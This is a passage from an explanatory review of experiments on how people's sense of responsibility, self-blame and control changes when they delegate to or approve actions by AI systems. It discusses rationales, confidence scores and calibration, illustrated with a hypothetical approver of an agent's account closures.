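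In study 4, people also gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave Jo for the same mistake, whether their partner was a human or an AI. According to Hüholt and Szech, Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people attribute more responsibility to an AI for their own misconduct than for somebody else's. An AI partner can apparently raise people's share of the responsibility compared with a human partner and still serve as an excuse.

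### Handing the decision over

In other experiments, people could choose whether to involve an AI in a moral decision. If people use AI to avoid responsibility, we would expect them to involve it more often when they have more responsibility, or to behave worse once it is involved.

Hüholt and Szech offered participants a choice between a real donation of $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and one of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision. Half could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, and those who delegated would not learn which charity received the money. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 28%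 delegated to the AI and 18% to a person.

The second experiment also measured felt responsibility. On a five-point scale, people who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision, and a further 0.24 points lower if they had delegated to the AI. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Handing over the decision may have reduced people's sense of responsibility, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to hand it over.

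A randomised part of the experiment gives better evidence about motives. Some participants knew that their decision could move real money, while others knew it was hypothetical. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. Hüholt and Szech think that people want to escape the burden of a real decision, and that an AI gives them a respectable way to do so, because "the AI will choose better" sounds like a reason, while passing a moral choice to a random stranger looks like evasion. In support, they found that participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the decision was real (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). There was no such difference among participants who could delegate to a person.

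The reasons that delegators gave in the first experiment complicate this account. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% (12 of 27) said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% (13 of 68) of those who delegated to the AI. Because far fewer people chose a human delegate, almost equal numbers in the two groups of 400 openly wanted to be rid of the responsibility. The AI attracted more delegators mostly because 30 people said it would make a better decision, while only one said so about a human. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly self-serving. It may also be sincere, since participants had no information about either delegate and might reasonably expect more of an AI than of a stranger.

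*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* studied a situation in which people could profit from avoiding responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. This took much longer, yet about 35% chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others did. Selfish people choosing ChatGPT more often is an unlikely explanation, because people with generous tendencies were more likely to choose it and would normally have given more. A control condition with an ordinary computer program helped separate the effect of the AI's perceived responsibility from the effect of distance between giver and recipient. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made it morally easier to keep the money. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on what people did and not on a measurement of how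 responsible they felt.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest changes in behaviour. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report after each roll, about 75% were honest. Honesty fell to about 50% when they trained the machine by choosing among example datasets, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate.

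In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan describes the machine as a psychological buffer and the vague goal as a source of plausible deniability. The experiments did not confirm this directly. The researchers asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but found no clear way to interpret the answers.

The effect also seems unlikely to be specific to AI. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a die-roll task, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a tax game, they intended machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%. The differences between ways of instructing the machine were far larger. Participants mostly cheated when they could set a goal and leave the rest to the machine, but mostly stayed honest when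 they had to spell out the lie.

Unlike all these participants, approvers haven't delegated the decision. The prompt "Close these 412 accounts" is closer to the explicit rule than to the dial, because the approver can see the action before agreeing to it. If Dana had earlier told the agent to "clean up the database" and left it to decide what that meant, she would have been closer to the dial. An approver can also turn a single approval into delegation by choosing the option that lets similar actions run in future without asking. These experiments suggest that some people will find that option attractive because it spares them the decision as well as saving time.

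### How one person could give all these answers

Suppose Dana rates her own responsibility for the closures, and her partner's, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Who handles the closures | Dana's rating of herself | Her rating of the partner | Her share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana alone | 90 | none | 100% |
| Dana and a colleague | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Dana and an AI agent | 70 | 45 | 61% |

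Comparing the first row with the third, as Salatino and colleagues compared working without and with an AI, shows that the AI lowered Dana's felt responsibility from 90 to 70. Comparing the second row with the third on a dividing slider, as Nyilasy and colleagues did, shows that the AI raised her share by 11 points. Both results are correct, even though she feels as responsible with the agent as with the colleague.

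The table doesn't show whether she would feel more responsible with the agent in absolute terms. One result from Hüholt and Szech suggests that she might. In their regression, people who kept the decision felt 0.16 points more responsible, on the five-point scale, when they could have delegated it to an AI than when they could have delegated it to a person. The difference is small, and these people had turned down the AI's help, unlike an approver who clicks "yes".

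How much choice a person has is separate from who their partner is. If Dana discovered that refusing only made the agent ask again, her responsibility rating might fall from 70 to 40 even though the agent hadn't changed. The drone experiment supports this kind of prediction, but it varied the number of available actions and didn't compare refusals that worked with refusals that didn't.

The likely effect of introducing an agent in a workplace therefore depends on what the agent replaces. If Dana used to go through the accounts herself, the evidence from the cadets suggests that she will feel less responsible than before. If she used to sign off lists drawn up by a junior colleague, she will probably take a larger share of the responsibility than before, because she no longer has a colleague to share it with. In either case, she needs to be able to keep the accounts open by refusing.

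## Do stated reasons change how much people blame themselves?

If Dana's prompt had proposed closing the accounts without giving a reason, and the harm had been the same, she might have blamed herself either more or less. There are good arguments for both, and the few experiments that bear on the question have found small differences or none.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that a rationale increases self-blame, because it gives the approver a chance to spot the error. Dana could have checked the reason on her prompt against what she knew about telephone customers. After the harm, she can see that she had the information she needed and didn't use it. In the path model of blame, the rationale raised her capacity to prevent the harm. It also made it harder for her to excuse herself by calling the machine inscrutable, since it had displayed its reasoning.

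The rival prediction is that a rationale reduces self-blame, because it makes the AI look like the author of the decision. Giving reasons, rather than just outputting "close", makes software look less like a tool and more like a colleague who has thought about the matter. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) makes this argument. Designers add explanations partly so that people can trace responsibility back to humans, but the explanations may instead shift responsibility to the algorithm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* supports one step of the argument with an experiment in which participants blamed an AI more when the researchers had led them to see more of a mind in it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of onlookers, based its design on scholars' opposite suggestion that an AI's explanations make humans look like the ones to blame.

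Both predictions could be right, but for different rationales. If a rationale exposes the agent's mistaken assumption, Dana can blame herself for missing it. A polished rationale that hides the assumption may let her think that any careful person would have agreed, which would reduce her self-blame even if she never thought of the AI as an author. The two effects could also cancel out, so an average difference of zero would not show that rationales have no effect.

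### Poisonous mushrooms

Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, ran the most direct test, using an imaginary mushroom hunt. In their first study, 410 people looked at 15 photographs and decided which mushrooms to pick for a meal, with help from an AI app called Forestly. 208 people saw only the app's classification, while the other 202 also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the classification and pictures of similar examples from the app's data.

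Everyone then read a short story in which they relied on the AI's recommendation, picked a mushroom and gave it to a friend. The mushroom was poisonous, and the friend suffered nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI and how much they blamed themselves, each from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("the greatest possible amount of blame").

People who had seen the pictures blamed the AI less, at 3.72 on average against 4.15, a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.25). They blamed themselves slightly more, at 5.53 against 5.34, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = .15).

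The second study, with 501 people, used a game with ten mushrooms and tested three rationales separately. One group saw heat maps, another saw similar examples, and a third saw highlighted areas with written labels for the features the app had detected there. A control group saw no rationale. The first study's finding that people blamed the AI less when they saw a rationale did not replicate. Blame of the AI averaged 4.72 in the control group and between 4.53 and 4.62 in the other three groups, none of which differed significantly from the control group. The results may differ because the first study had combined two kinds of picture, or because its result was partly luck.

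The results for self-blame were as follows. A positive difference means that people blamed themselves more with the rationale.

| Rationale | Self-blame without it | Self-blame with it | Difference | Effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: heat map and similar examples | 5.34 | 5.53 | 0.19 | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.34) |
| Study 2: heat map | 4.61 | 4.71 | 0.10 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.31) |
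| Study 2: similar examples | 4.61 | 4.95 | 0.34 | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.50) |
| Study 2: labelled areas | 4.61 | 4.74 | 0.13 | 0.10 (−0.15 to 0.34) |

The interval for similar examples in the second study just excludes zero, but it isn't corrected for the fact that the researchers compared three groups with the same control group. Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance. After correction, the result is not significant (p = .15).

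Rationales could still raise self-blame moderately, but a large fall is hard to reconcile with the data. One unit of d is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale here, so the intervals include increases of up to about half a point for three of the comparisons and 0.7 points for similar examples. They include decreases of no more than about a quarter of a point.

Combining the studies narrows the range a little. The average increase across the three rationale groups in the second study was 0.19 points, the same as in the first. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating those three groups as one, gives an overall effect of about d = 0.14, with an interval from about zero to 0.28. This combines results from different pictures and slightly different stories, so it is only a guide to the likely size. If the true effect is that small, an experiment would need about 800 people per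 group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly four times as many as in the first study.

### What the mushroom story left out

Participants had seen heat maps for other mushrooms, but the story did not describe the one for the poisonous mushroom, so they did not know whether it had highlighted the cap or a patch of grass behind it. If they had known it highlighted the grass, they could have blamed themselves for missing an obvious warning. Without that detail, they had no specific warning sign to regret missing, so the experiment had little chance of confirming the first prediction.

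The second study asked people whether they could have recognised the wrong classification. The average answer was 2.67 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. People who thought they could have recognised it blamed themselves more, as the first prediction implies, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in self-blame between people. The perceived severity of the poisoning correlated more strongly with self-blame, at 0.25. Leichtmann and colleagues report no test of whether the rationales made people more likely to think they could have caught the error, though the first prediction depends on that effect.

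Participants' comments suggest that the effects may also be small because people blame themselves for choices that didn't depend on the explanation. One person who accepted blame wrote that they could have had an expert evaluate the mushroom, which was possible whatever the app displayed. Someone who blames themselves for trusting an app with a friend's health will do so with or without a heat map. Similarly, Dana may mainly regret not opening the list of accounts, which she could have done even if the prompt had given no reason.

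The results didn't support the second prediction either. If people had been shifting blame from themselves to the AI, those who blamed the AI more should have blamed themselves less, but there was almost no correlation between the two ratings (0.01). People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (0.63), and only a few participants wrote as though the app had made them do it. Participants also saw little agency in the app. On five-point scales, they rated it an average of 1.99 for having a mind of its own and 1.80 for having free will. An agent that explains itself in fluent sentences might seem to have more agency than an app that colours in photographs, but none of the groups saw explanations of that kind.

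These experiments also can't show how confidence scores affect self-blame, because the researchers did not compare people who saw scores with people who didn't. The app displayed percentages between 40% and 100% for its top classifications. The researchers suggest that users might feel deceived by an app that was confident but wrong, and blame it more, but they leave testing this to a future experiment.

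### Responsibility for car prices

A more recent experiment seems to support the second prediction. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) conclude that explanations shift responsibility towards the AI, and that this shift leads people to follow wrong advice.

The 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was 98% accurate in ordinary testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they had done. After the last car, they rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome.

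The researchers counted wrong switches, in which a participant abandoned a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. Participants averaged about one each, and 53% made none. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the explanation affects perceived transparency, which affects wrong switches both directly and through two other ratings. Each link has a standardised coefficient, where 0 means no relationship. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the effect that the model implies for that route.

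| Route from explanation to wrong switches | Coefficients | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, then responsibility given to the AI | 0.192 × 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.042 |
| Transparency, then trust in the AI's competence | 0.192 × 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.041 |
| Transparency alone | 0.192 × −0.255 | −0.049 |

The later links in the responsibility route look strong, but the explanation changed perceived transparency only a little, so the product of the links is small, at 0.042. Given the spread of scores in this experiment, that is about 0.11 extra wrong switches per person over the 12 cars, or one extra mistake for every nine people. The direct route, in which transparency helps people resist wrong advice, has a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction. The three routes add up to about 0.03.

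Even that estimate assumes that each link is causal. The researchers randomised only the explanation, so the most trustworthy comparison is between people who saw one and people who did not. The correlation between seeing an explanation and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, which is not statistically significant, since with 200 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.14. The 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.04 to 0.24. The explanation may have shifted some responsibility to the AI, perhaps a third of a point on the seven-point scale, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making wrong switches was similar (0.105) and also not significant.

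### Why the strong links are weak evidence

The coefficient of 0.664 relates two ratings that the same people gave in the same questionnaire. Someone who was impressed by the AI might rate it as clear, competent and responsible for the result without basing any of these ratings on another. Ratings of transparency and competence correlated 0.77, which suggests that a general impression contributed to both. Random assignment protects the comparison between people who did and didn't see an explanation from this problem, because people who already liked AI should have ended up in both groups in similar numbers.

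The link between responsibility and wrong switches is also hard to interpret because participants rated the AI's responsibility after making all their decisions. One statement they rated was that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation". Somebody who had changed several answers to match the AI's would have been right to agree. Following the AI could therefore have caused the rating, instead of the rating reflecting an attitude that led people to follow the AI. Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, but both concerned the relationship between trust and responsibility, and neither reversed the link between responsibility and wrong switches.

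*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) shows how far self-reports and randomised or controlled comparisons can differ. Participants who found the AI's recommendations easier to explain also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. Yet explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. The researchers compare some of their findings to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust whatever they contain. An approver who is reassured by a reason without reading it closely misses the chance to catch an error and gets little sense of who wrote it.

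The car experiment also did not measure how responsible participants felt. All four responsibility statements were about the AI, including one that it should get credit for most of what had been accomplished. Nobody had been harmed, so participants had no harm to blame themselves for. Matschak and colleagues define the concept as giving responsibility to the AI "rather than to oneself", but in the mushroom ratings, blame of the AI and self-blame were unrelated.

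### What clinicians say about reasons

Clinicians regularly justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, so their views are a useful check on experiments about mushrooms and cars. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three cases, based on the day of the month they were born. In an intensive care case, the AI recommended a treatment outside clinical guidelines. In an emergency case, the AI and the clinicians disagreed while a team had to decide quickly who needed treatment first. In a cancer case, the AI recommended a treatment that was tailored to the patient but outside the guidelines.

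On a five-point scale, the clinicians gave an average rating of 4.32 to explainability, which covered how important it was to understand the basis of the AI's decision. Responsibility averaged 4.33 and trustworthiness only 3.22. The clinicians rated explainability lowest in the emergency case (3.92) and highest in the cancer case (4.54). Moldt and colleagues suggest that clinicians want reasons most when they would have to defend departing from the guidelines, though the cases differed in too many ways to be sure.

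The clinicians also rated statements that set these values against each other. One was, roughly, that clear accountability reduces the need for transparency. Average agreement was between 3.10 and 3.52, not far above the midpoint, so for many of them, knowing who answers for a decision did not remove the need for reasons. They agreed more strongly that they would put explanation before trust, with averages between 3.57 and 4.00. This fits better with the idea that responsible people need a rationale to do their job than with the idea that a rationale lets them leave the job to the AI.

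These results show what clinicians thought of explanations but not what effect explanations had, because the study didn't compare clinicians who saw a case with a rationale to clinicians who saw the same case without one. The three questions behind the responsibility score also had an internal consistency of 0.35, where researchers usually look for about 0.7, so answers to one question did little to predict answers to the others. The paper describes the questions as assessing the responsibility "of the AI system", then takes the high scores as a sign that clinicians kept accountability with the physician. The score of 4.33 therefore isn't a usable measure of how responsible the clinicians felt. The participants were also attending a course on medical teaching, which may have attracted people who think about responsibility more than most.

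### A question that researchers seldom ask

Very little of the extensive research on AI explanations measures how approvers feel about their own part in a decision. Reinhard and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, a review in the journal *Information Systems Frontiers*, analysed 107 experimental user studies published between 2000 and 2025. They counted 51 that measured trust, 37 that measured whether people accepted the AI's advice and 35 that measured how well people performed the task. Their detailed coding scheme has no category for users' own responsibility or self-blame, though it lists "perceived accountability" as a component of trust in the AI. The review discusses one study of blame, the onlooker experiment mentioned earlier, and classifies it under fairness.

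If self-blame were a common outcome in this field, a review of 107 studies would probably have included a category for it. Some researchers may still have asked about responsibility. The review searched 20 journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction and then followed up citations, so it could miss work published elsewhere, such as the mushroom experiments on blame, which appeared in a psychology journal.

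The first prediction assumes that rationales give people a real opportunity to catch mistakes, but only seven of the 107 studies measured whether people recognised the AI's errors. Reinhard and colleagues found mixed results. In one experiment, people were better at identifying wrong advice when they saw which changes to the input would have changed the AI's answer. In others, explanations made errors harder to spot, partly because they gave people too much to take in. However, self-blame depends on what people believe afterwards. Dana could overlook the flaw in a rationale, as most busy people would, and still be convinced after the hospital telephones that it had been obvious.

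Researchers could easily add the missing question. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people who had reported illegal online content with an AI's help rated how responsible they felt for the outcomes of their reporting decisions. They also answered separate questions about whether they felt in control and whether they could easily override the AI. Researchers could put the same three questions to people who had seen a rationale and people who had not.

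Questions about responsibility and questions about guilt can also produce different answers. In *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), people imagined that they had followed bad advice from either a person or a computer. They felt less responsible when the advice came from the computer, but their guilt, regret and disappointment did not differ. The responsibility result conflicts with the later finding that people take a larger share of responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, and the researchers wondered whether their scenarios had confused participants. Even so, a rationale that leaves self-blame unchanged may still change how responsible people feel.

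### Which prediction does better

The results fit the first prediction a little better than the second, which requires self-blame to fall. Self-blame was slightly higher with a rationale in all four mushroom comparisons, although three of them used the same control group, so the four results are not independent. The car experiment is the best evidence that reasons make an AI seem more responsible, but its randomised part was inconclusive and it did not measure self-blame. If a rationale does increase self-blame on average, the increase is probably a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale.

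The first prediction applies only to reasons that could have revealed the error, so the average effect of giving reasons may be the wrong thing to measure. A better experiment would vary whether the reason reveals the mistaken assumption. One group of approvers could see "No sign-ins for 24 months", which conflicts with what Dana knows about telephone customers. A second could see "Inactive under the standard retention policy", which sounds just as reasonable but hides the assumption. A third could see no reason. After the same harm, all three groups would rate their own blame and the AI's on separate scales.

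If the first prediction is right, people who saw the revealing reason should blame themselves most. If the second is right, both groups that saw a reason should blame themselves less than the group that saw none. Or only the vague reason may reduce self-blame, because it sounds official and gives people no sign of a problem that they could have noticed. In that case, a company that used vague reasons in its prompts would make approvers feel better after a mistake without helping them prevent the next one.

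## Do reasons and confidence scores restore the feeling of control?

Giving reasons might change how much in control people feel, even when it barely changes how much they blame themselves. Much of the research on this comes from aviation and driving, where the main worry is that people who supervise a machine stop feeling in control and then miss its failures. Telling them what the machine is about to do, or how confident it is, seems to restore some of the feeling of control. The effect varies with the machine and the measure, and it is unclear whether it also restores their feeling of responsibility.

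### Why automation weakens the sense of agency

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes the sense of agency as depending on a sequence in which a person forms an intention, acts on it and sees the effect. The feeling comes partly from what happens before the action, such as how easily the person chose it, and partly from whether the effect matches what they expected. Automation interferes with both. When the machine selects the action, the operator has no plan of their own to compare with the result, and if the machine's workings are opaque, the operator can't predict its next step either.

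In the flight simulator experiment mentioned earlier, binding fell as the computer did more of the work, and so did participants' ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre that avoided another aircraft. Pagliari and colleagues suspect that this loss contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which supervisors are slow to notice a failure and don't know what to do when they have to take over.

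If unpredictability is part of the problem, telling operators what the system will do next should help. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested this in two experiments in which participants supervised an aircraft and messages announced the system's next action. The messages improved performance and made participants more accepting of the system. Pagliari and colleagues report that the sense of control also rose. However, in their own summary, Le Goff and colleagues claim to have shown benefits only for acceptance and performance, and suggest that the approach could help maintain a high sense of control.

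An approval prompt already contains an announcement of this kind. Dana reads "Close these 412 accounts" before the agent closes anything, so she can predict its next step even if the prompt gives no reason. The aviation experiments therefore support telling approvers clearly what will happen, but they don't show that giving a reason adds anything.

Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations strengthen people's sense of agency, and that this makes them more willing to accept the system. Greater acceptance is a sensible goal for a driving aid that people would otherwise switch off. But Dana's job is to refuse bad proposals, and a message that makes her readier to accept whatever the agent does could make her worse at it.

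### Reasons about the next step and reasons about the goal

Researchers distinguish proximal reasons, which describe what a system is doing now, from distal reasons, which describe the purpose of that action. A self-driving car could display "moving to the left lane" (proximal), "avoiding the traffic jam ahead" (distal) or both.

*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested proximal and distal reasons in a driving simulation. Participants either controlled the movement themselves or had help from an AI, which gave one kind of reason, both or neither. The AI's involvement lowered participants' ratings of how much in control they felt. Reasons restored some of that feeling, especially when the AI gave both kinds. The amount restored could be most of the loss or a barely noticeable fraction of it, and a designer would want to know which before putting two reasons on every prompt.

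A conference poster by Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, reports a consistent result. In a similar driving set-up, an implicit measure of agency was highest when the car explained both its immediate action and its goal. Ratings and implicit measures often give different results, so it is mildly reassuring that both favour combining the two explanations.

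Goals may matter because people mind losing control of them more than of the details. Pagliari and colleagues describe a semi-automatic system that blended the operator's movements with an ideal path. Operators felt almost as much agency as under manual control and performed better. When the system instead steered towards the goal for them, their sense of agency fell sharply. If the driving results carry over, it is worth adding the agent's purpose to prompts that leave it out, such as Claude Code's.

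In the driving simulation, reasons helped less when the outcome went against what participants had said they wanted. The theory can account for this, since a reason helps people predict the machine but can't turn an unwanted result into the one they intended. Someone who wanted to turn left and reads a clear explanation of why the car is turning right can predict the car, but still knows that they aren't choosing the route. The benefit also depended on how engaged participants were, which is a concern for approval prompts because people who answer dozens of them a day are unlikely to stay engaged with each one.

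A rationale might weaken an approver's feeling that the decision is their own. *The Transparency Paradox* raises this possibility along with the more familiar one that detailed reasons support autonomy by helping people make an informed choice. If the agent has already listed everything Dana would have considered, agreeing with it may feel like signing somebody else's work.

### Showing how sure the system is

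A confidence score gives the operator some idea of when the system is likely to fail, but no reasons. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (Vantrepotte, Berberian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that is enough to strengthen the sense of agency. Participants had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. They chose the direction in some conditions and had no choice in others. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the system's confidence in the direction to take.

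Participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better when they were shown the system's confidence. The same was true when the direction was chosen for them. This is surprising because taking away people's choices usually weakens their sense of agency, and participants in the drone experiment felt less responsible when the AI left them one option.

Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute the result to reduced cognitive load, because participants no longer had to make a difficult decision. This fits the idea that the sense of agency depends partly on how easily a person settles on an action. In experiments that Pagliari and colleagues review, people felt more in control of what followed a key press when images too brief to notice had nudged them towards it. Success may also have contributed, since people tend to feel more agency when a task goes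 well, even if they know that something else was mostly responsible. The choice participants gave up, which way some dots were moving, also had no moral weight, unlike the choice people give up when they follow orders to hurt someone.

A 2023 follow-up tested whether the system's reliability made a difference, using the same kind of task. The 34 participants with usable data watched a cloud of dots drifting left or right among randomly moving ones, and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the key themselves on half the trials and pressed the one the system selected on the other half. On half the trials they also saw the system's confidence, from 1 to 100. The researchers measured agency by intentional binding, with a sound after each key press, so larger underestimates of the delay between press and sound in the table suggest a stronger sense of agency.

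| Average underestimate of the delay (ms) | Participant chose | System chose | Low-reliability system | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence hidden | 121 | 156 | 134 | 147 | 134 |
| Confidence shown | 153 | 147 | 184 | 146 | 121 |

The researchers published four of these figures (121 and 156 in the top row, 184 and 121 in the bottom row). The others are calculated from their overall averages.

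Showing confidence had no significant effect overall. The averages were about 150 ms with the score and 138 ms without it. But the score did change how participants responded to the system's reliability. When they could see it, they underestimated the delay most with the least reliable system and least with the most reliable one. When they couldn't, reliability made no significant difference. On this measure, the sense of agency was therefore strongest when the least reliable system displayed its confidence.

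The odd effect of having the system choose also appeared again, but only when the score was hidden. Participants then underestimated the delay more when the system chose than when they did. Showing the score removed this difference, mainly because the underestimate for free choices rose from 121 to 153 ms. The score may have helped most when participants could use it to decide, but the reported tests compared free choices with imposed ones and did not test that rise separately.

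The researchers attribute the reliability result to effort. They suggest that people who see that a system's confidence is low pay more attention to the task and therefore feel more agency. But Vantrepotte and colleagues had attributed stronger agency to a lighter cognitive load. Both could be true if easier choices and closer supervision each strengthen the feeling, but the follow-up did not measure effort directly. A simpler possible explanation is that attention changes how people perceive time. The follow-up can't rule this out because it had no trials in which participants only watched and no ratings of control.

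### What makes a confidence score accurate

A score of 96% is helpful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its proposals are right as often as it predicts. Of all the proposals it marks "90%", nine in ten should be right.

Suppose Dana's agent has made 100 proposals, some marked 95% and the rest 70%, and she later checks them all.

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Right | Share right | Gap |
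|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 0 points |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points |

The agent is well calibrated at 95% confidence and overconfident at 70%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of proposals. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

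A well-calibrated score can still be unhelpful. This agent was right 77 times out of 100. If it had marked every proposal "77%", its calibration error would have been zero, but Dana couldn't have used the scores to decide which proposals to check. She needs calibrated scores that are also lower for risky proposals than for safe ones.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. Their 184 participants answered 20 difficult logic puzzles alone. After each one, they saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers counted its confidence as calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and as miscalibrated on seven, where the reverse was true. The other five had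 medium labels.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23) after they saw calibrated advice, and by 2 points (about 0 to 4) after they saw miscalibrated advice. Misleading labels made participants more prone both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice. The researchers measured each tendency with an index on which 1 means that the harmful response was as common as the helpful one. The index for following wrong advice was 0.46 on miscalibrated puzzles and 0.14 on calibrated ones. The index for rejecting right advice was 6.29 on miscalibrated puzzles and 0.54 on calibrated ones.

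The contrast is real, but it mostly shows that people follow confidence labels. Each participant saw both kinds of puzzle. The high and low labels were right on eight puzzles and wrong on seven, so overall they were almost useless as a guide. Someone who believed every label would have done well on the eight and badly on the seven without noticing any difference between them. Fregosi and colleagues think participants did sense some difference, because participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). But the ratings could also differ because a right answer is easier to recognise once somebody has suggested it.

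Judging calibration one puzzle at a time is also stricter than the usual definition. An AI that is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is well calibrated, but Fregosi and colleagues' method would count the other 10% as miscalibrated. No real system can avoid all such cases, so the 20-point gain is probably more than a designer could get by improving calibration. The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that the puzzles came in a fixed order and differed between the two groups.

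Other experiments found smaller benefits. In Cao, Liu and Huang's *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), displaying the model's uncertainty did not reduce overreliance, where people abandon their own answers for the AI's wrong ones. Expressing the uncertainty as calibrated frequencies ("right in 8 out of 10 cases") did help people adjust how confident they were. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis when its confidence was low. A low score can apparently make people stop and think, but an agent that displays 96% on most of its prompts will seldom have that effect.

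### Confidence that comes from the AI

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each one. In the middle round, they gave their own prediction and confidence rating before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%.

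In the middle round, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's (d = 0.42). It stayed closer in the last round, when they worked without the AI (d = 0.30 compared with the first round). In each case, people rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's, so their general sense of how sure to be had changed and they weren't simply copying its number. Practice may account for part of the change, because no group did all three rounds alone.

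The AI's 80% confidence was appropriate for its own accuracy, but participants working alone were right only about 64% of the time, so anyone who adopted that confidence would have been overconfident by 16 points. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect, and their confidence in the last round was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Many approvers get no such feedback. Dana learns about a wrong closure only if a customer complains, so she could adopt the agent's confidence and go months without being corrected.

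Scores may affect people's confidence more than reasons do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation made no difference to participants' confidence in their decisions, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI was highly certain than when it was not. Participants' confidence was only about 0.14 points lower when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was right, so they remained confident in many decisions they had made with bad advice.

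Confidence in a decision is also different from a feeling of control, even though both make an approver more comfortable. In the dot experiment, people were more confident when they chose the direction than when the system did (5.87 versus 5.41 out of 8), but their sense of agency, measured implicitly, was weakest when they chose without seeing a score. Dana could be sure that closing the accounts was right and still feel that the agent was in charge.

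### The missing measure of responsibility

These experiments on scores and stated intentions measured control, the perception of time, confidence, accuracy or acceptance, but not moral responsibility. The sense of agency is an unreliable guide to how responsible people feel. Fregosi and colleagues warn that miscalibrated scores could shift responsibility away from clinicians, but they did not test this. Faas and colleagues asked about moral responsibility but did not vary a confidence score, and neither did the mushroom experiments. There seems to be no experiment that varies only the confidence score and asks approvers how morally responsible they feel.

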